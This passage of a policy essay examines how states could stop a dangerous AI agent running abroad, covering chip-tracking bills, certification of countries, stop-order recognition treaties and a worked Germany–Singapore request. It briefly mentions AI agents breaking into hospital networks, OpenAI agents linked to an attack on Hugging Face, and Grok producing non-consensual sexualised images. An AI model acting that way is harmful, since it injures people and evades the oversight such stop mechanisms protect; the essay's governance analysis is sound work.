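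The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would originally have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. A House committee later approved a revised version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November 2026, the draft allowed for facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would be much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip.

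The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Before the software's release, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* described it as an optional update, so a smuggler could choose not to install it.

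The bill gained support after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang testified to Congress in early December about smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies.

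On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would impose chip-tracking duties on businesses. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences matter because companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

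China objected to chip tracking well before the defence bill. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If Beijing sees even a location check as a threat, it is unlikely to accept an off-switch that Washington controls.

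An American tracking law would also not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. To verify a shared shutdown rule, inspectors would need access to those chips and the factories that make them, and only China can grant that access. China would presumably ask for the same access to American data centres.

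## What legal arrangement could secure a stop across borders?

Even if inspectors could prove that a dangerous agent was running on a server in Singapore, Singapore would have no general duty to turn the server off if Germany asked. The main proposals for changing this rely on trade, national law, a treaty on AI development, or agreements between states to carry out each other's stop orders.

### Certifying countries

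Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to regulate its AI companies to an agreed minimum standard. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips.

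Aviation already has a similar arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The FAA had no power over Mexico's regulator, but the limit on flights gave the Mexican government a strong reason to improve its supervision of airlines.

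Trade sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country could lose its own certificate if it kept trading freely with uncertified countries.

The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can test toys for lead but can't tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped design them. A ban on AI services would be more practical. Certification is also a judgement about how a country regulates over years, so it would help stop a running agent only if the standards required certified countries to act quickly on foreign stop requests.

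### A working stop in each country

Perez proposes a two-layer reform. The first layer is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system. It combines a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where it can be halted, emergency authority over infrastructure such as servers, and a right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence.

An American case shows why access to evidence matters. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. As Perez points out, an outsider can't easily confirm a deletion, partly because further training can make a copied model hard to recognise.

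The reform barely addresses borders, and Perez expressly leaves the territorial scope of stop orders to others. If the United States, Germany and Singapore all adopted it, a German official still couldn't give orders in Singapore. But an official in Singapore would have the power to stop the server, and a cloud company would have a duty to be able to stop it.

The second layer is preparation for a stop that fails, including backup services that don't depend on AI. A country can adopt it without anyone else's consent. A German hospital that can treat patients with its network down is safer whatever Singapore decides, although the agent can still attack others.

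### Treaties on AI development

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, contrary to the usual objection that neither will hold back while the other races ahead.

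Whether a government prefers restraint to racing depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Suppose it values a lead over its rival at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and a loss of control at −50. If racing carries a 5% risk of losing control, its expected value is 7 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50), so the government would race even if its rival held back. At a 10% risk, the expected value falls to 4, so restraint is better. Two governments that agree on this reasoning could therefore still disagree about whether to race if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 10%.

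Restraint also makes sense only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. In the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban training above one computing threshold and require monitoring above a lower one. Developers would report their code, data and estimated computing to an international technical body, and a monitored training run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial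 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They accept that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

Other proposals would let more development continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by an agreement on chips.

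These treaties could reduce the number of dangerous systems. But a rule on training wouldn't oblige Singapore to disconnect an agent built on a model trained years earlier.

### Carrying out a foreign stop order

Under a recognition agreement, a state would promise to enforce another state's stop order through its own authorities. The EU's AI Act already does this in part, because one country's justified measure against a non-compliant system binds every member state. If a system complies with the act but is still dangerous, the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose other measures. Recognition is therefore strongest where a system has broken a rule that all the states share. It would be weaker between states such as Germany and Singapore, which have no common AI law.

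Existing agreements on court judgments wouldn't require other countries to enforce a regulator's emergency shutdown order. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, for instance, excludes administrative matters and interim measures.

The table compares the four designs against the six conditions for an enforceable rule.

| Condition | Certification | Perez's reform | Development treaty | Recognition agreement |
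|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named addressee | States | Whoever controls each site | States and, through them, developers | One authority in each state |
| Determinate duty | Depends on standards that states have yet to agree | Maintain a working stop | Stay below a training threshold | Act on a valid request by a deadline |
| Obtainable evidence | Reviews of how each state regulates | Legal right of access | Reports and inspectors | The sender's records, then proof of the stop |
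| Authority with power to act | National regulators | National authorities | An international body and its members | The receiving state's authority |
| Sanction | Loss of market access | Whatever national law provides | Whatever the parties agree | None unless the agreement adds one |
| Reach | Any state that needs the members' markets | Ends at the border | States that join | States that join |

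Of the four arrangements, only recognition of foreign stop orders is aimed directly at a single agent running abroad, but it carries no sanction. States could supply one by making prompt action on those orders a condition of certification, which has a sanction but no emergency procedure.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days, although no treaty obliged them to follow one another. Two of the aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. China acted first, and the United States, where Boeing built the aircraft, acted after the other main aviation regulators had.

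| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Evidence at the time | Allowed it to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | Two nearly new aircraft had crashed soon after take-off | December 2021; passenger flights resumed in January 2023 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | The regulator couldn't rule out similar causes | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | Satellite data suggested similar flight paths | January 2021 |
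| United States | 13 March 2019 | Satellite data and evidence from the crash site | November 2020 |

On 12 March 2019 the FAA still saw no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. None of the four authorities had established the cause of the crashes when it acted. The American order let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", which describes a safe state more clearly than the EU's AI Act does.

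Perez draws attention to how the grounding ended. The FAA required proof that the danger was gone, and each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. The agency set no date for the aircraft's return and didn't wait for the accident investigation to finish. Other regulators checked the repairs for themselves, and the EU and Canada added requirements. The Americans therefore couldn't reopen the world's airspace to the aircraft alone, and they had earlier been unable to keep it open.

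Separate national decisions worked because an airliner is no use in a country where it can't land. Airlines had 387 of these aircraft, each with its own registration number, and a country protected the people below as soon as it closed its airspace to them. Banning an AI agent doesn't give a country the same protection, because the agent can attack from abroad and its operator can make another copy in minutes. Regulators also can't make every holder of an open-weight model install a repair.

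When governments act separately against software, they may protect some of their own users without stopping its misuse elsewhere. This happened with the chatbot Grok, which in December 2025 began generating thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including images of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* recounts that Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of X. Grok's developer, xAI, then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal, so people elsewhere could go on making them.

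The comparison works better for a model that its provider hosts. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars in the United States by sending them a software update over the air, without taking any off the road. A provider can similarly repair or withdraw a model it hosts everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### One request from Germany to Singapore

Suppose Germany and Singapore have agreed to carry out each other's stop orders. No such agreement exists, and the time limits below are only illustrations. An agent on a rented server in Singapore is breaking into German hospital networks. It runs on an open-weight model, so no model provider can switch it off.

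| Step | What happens | Time from request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A German office open day and night sends a signed request to its counterpart in Singapore | 0 hours |
| Evidence | The request includes hospital records of the attack and the server's address | 0 hours |
| Time limit | Singapore compares the records with the cloud company's traffic, then accepts the request or refuses with reasons | 2 hours |
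| Execution | Singapore orders the cloud company to disconnect the server, save its records and look for copies | 3 hours |
| Proof | The company provides a signed log, an inspector checks the server, and the hospitals report whether the attack has ended | 12 hours |
| Appeal | The company's customer can challenge the order, which lapses unless a judge in Singapore confirms it | 72 hours |
| Restart | An independent evaluator checks the repair, and Singapore restores access in stages | When the evidence is good enough |
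| Compensation | Germany pays if its evidence was wrong; Singapore pays if it disconnected the wrong server | 6 months |

Germany could request a shutdown without identifying the model or explaining why the agent was attacking. Requiring that information would have made a request useless during the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until days later. The low standard of proof is acceptable because the first order is short and reversible. Keeping the server off for months should require much stronger evidence.

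Singapore would need some grounds for refusal, but an open-ended right to refuse would leave Germany with little more than it has now. The 1958 New York Convention offers a model. Under it, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards and can refuse only on seven grounds. A stop agreement might allow refusal if the records didn't match the server, if disconnecting the server would endanger lives, or if the server was used for national defence. Governments would probably insist on the defence exception, and Singapore could abuse it to keep a server running.

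The order also has to specify what state to leave the server in. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. Perez recounts that nothing supplied the air brakes once the locomotive was off. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Cutting the power to a server could also stop a safety system that someone else depends on, so the cloud company should find out what else the machine does before shutting it down.

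Disconnecting one server may leave copies of an AI system on others. America's TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person in it, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cloud company could have a similar duty to search its own machines. That duty would not cover copies held by other companies, so Germany would have to send new requests for those, perhaps to other countries.

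An appeal raises the question of which country's courts should hear it. Under EU law on cross-border evidence, courts in the country that issued an order generally hear challenges to the reasons for it. Under the same approach, a German court would decide whether the hospitals' records justified the request, and a court in Singapore would decide whether officials there had carried it out lawfully. But the customer would need lawyers in two countries, so the judge in Singapore should at least be able to suspend an order with an obvious mistake.

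Compensation has to be large enough to discourage careless requests but not so large that it deters officials from making justified ones. A mistaken 72-hour stop would cost €360,000 if the server belonged to an online shop that lost €5,000 an hour, but €360 million if it belonged to a payments network that lost €5 million an hour. Faced with the larger sum, a German official might hesitate while the attack continued.

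An owner can also keep losing money after a system restarts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued another with the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Compensation for only the hours a server was off could therefore fall far short of its owner's losses.

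A shared fund could spread these costs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines pooled compensation in fields such as vaccines and nuclear power as a model for addressing cross-border harm from AI. The paper is about harm that AI causes, but a fund could also cover mistaken stops. The requesting state could pay a share so that it still had a reason to be careful.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and rivals

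In the example, Singapore has consented in advance, and its own officials check the evidence and act under Singapore's law. This should ease a government's concern that such an agreement lets foreigners decide what runs on its territory. Singapore may also have some responsibility already, since another Just Security article says international law arguably requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. But that duty is too uncertain to give much support to an official who needs a server switched off the same night.

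States that stay out are a more serious problem, because an operator who expects a stop order can rent a server in one of them. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of states and using market access to draw in others. *Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility of middle powers setting conditions for access to their markets. Such pressure could work on a country that earns a lot from cloud computing, but much less well on one already under heavy sanctions. It would also be very expensive to use against the United States or China.

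*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require its parties to assist, or at least not impede, measures against dangerous AI development in states outside the treaty. This would make staying out less attractive, but a mistaken suspicion about a data centre could lead to an international conflict.

Companies and governments will also worry about revealing their secrets. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators deal with companies, partly so that international inspectors couldn't take a laboratory's methods back to their own countries. MIRI's draft would allow the technical body to examine data only under supervision, perhaps in person at a secure site. A stop request requires less disclosure than either, since the hospitals' records and the server's address reveal nothing about how anyone trained the model.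 Disclosure is harder when the best evidence comes from spying, because Germany might prefer to let an attack continue for a few hours rather than reveal how it knew about it.

A government could also use stop requests to hurt a rival's companies. Trager and colleagues want the certification body's board to include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society, to make political misuse harder. In the worked example, the 72-hour limit and Germany's liability would limit the damage, but a company could still permanently lose customers after three days without service.

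All of this could take too long to negotiate. UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic and verification close to impossible. It notes that aviation's rules took decades to develop, while governments may have a few years at best for frontier AI. Just Security therefore proposes agreements that governments could put into effect within months. Safety institutes would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours, and each country would have to make at least a minimum response that its law already allowed. That response could be as little as contacting the cloud company, which is well short of a duty to stop the server.

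### The case for agreeing on less

States don't need common rules on every AI problem, and each extra subject gives them something else to disagree about. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation on overseeing computing providers, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and tracing the origin of content. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias.

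Emergency stops are a good candidate for international agreement on all four questions. An agent can cause harm abroad, its operator can move it to a more permissive country, many governments couldn't investigate it alone, and an order is useless if the recipient can't understand or authenticate it. Germany and Singapore could agree on stops while keeping completely different rules on privacy or bias.

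*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention with a wide scope but specific obligations only on issues where states already converge, so that they can start small without ruling out more. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly recommends starting with a shared definition of a critical incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. That window would be useful for learning from incidents but far too slow for stopping the agent in the hospitals.

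The weakness of this approach is that states may agree most readily to the parts that demand the least of them. They could spend years improving incident reports and never accept a duty to act on one. People who think superintelligence could arrive soon, as MIRI does, have reason to doubt that a gradual approach will establish that duty in time.

Even a short agreement can fail if its wording is too narrow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which the wording allowed. Similarly, if an agreement required stopping a named model, an operator could evade it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. A duty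 to end the attack, whichever version of the model was carrying it out, would be much harder to evade.
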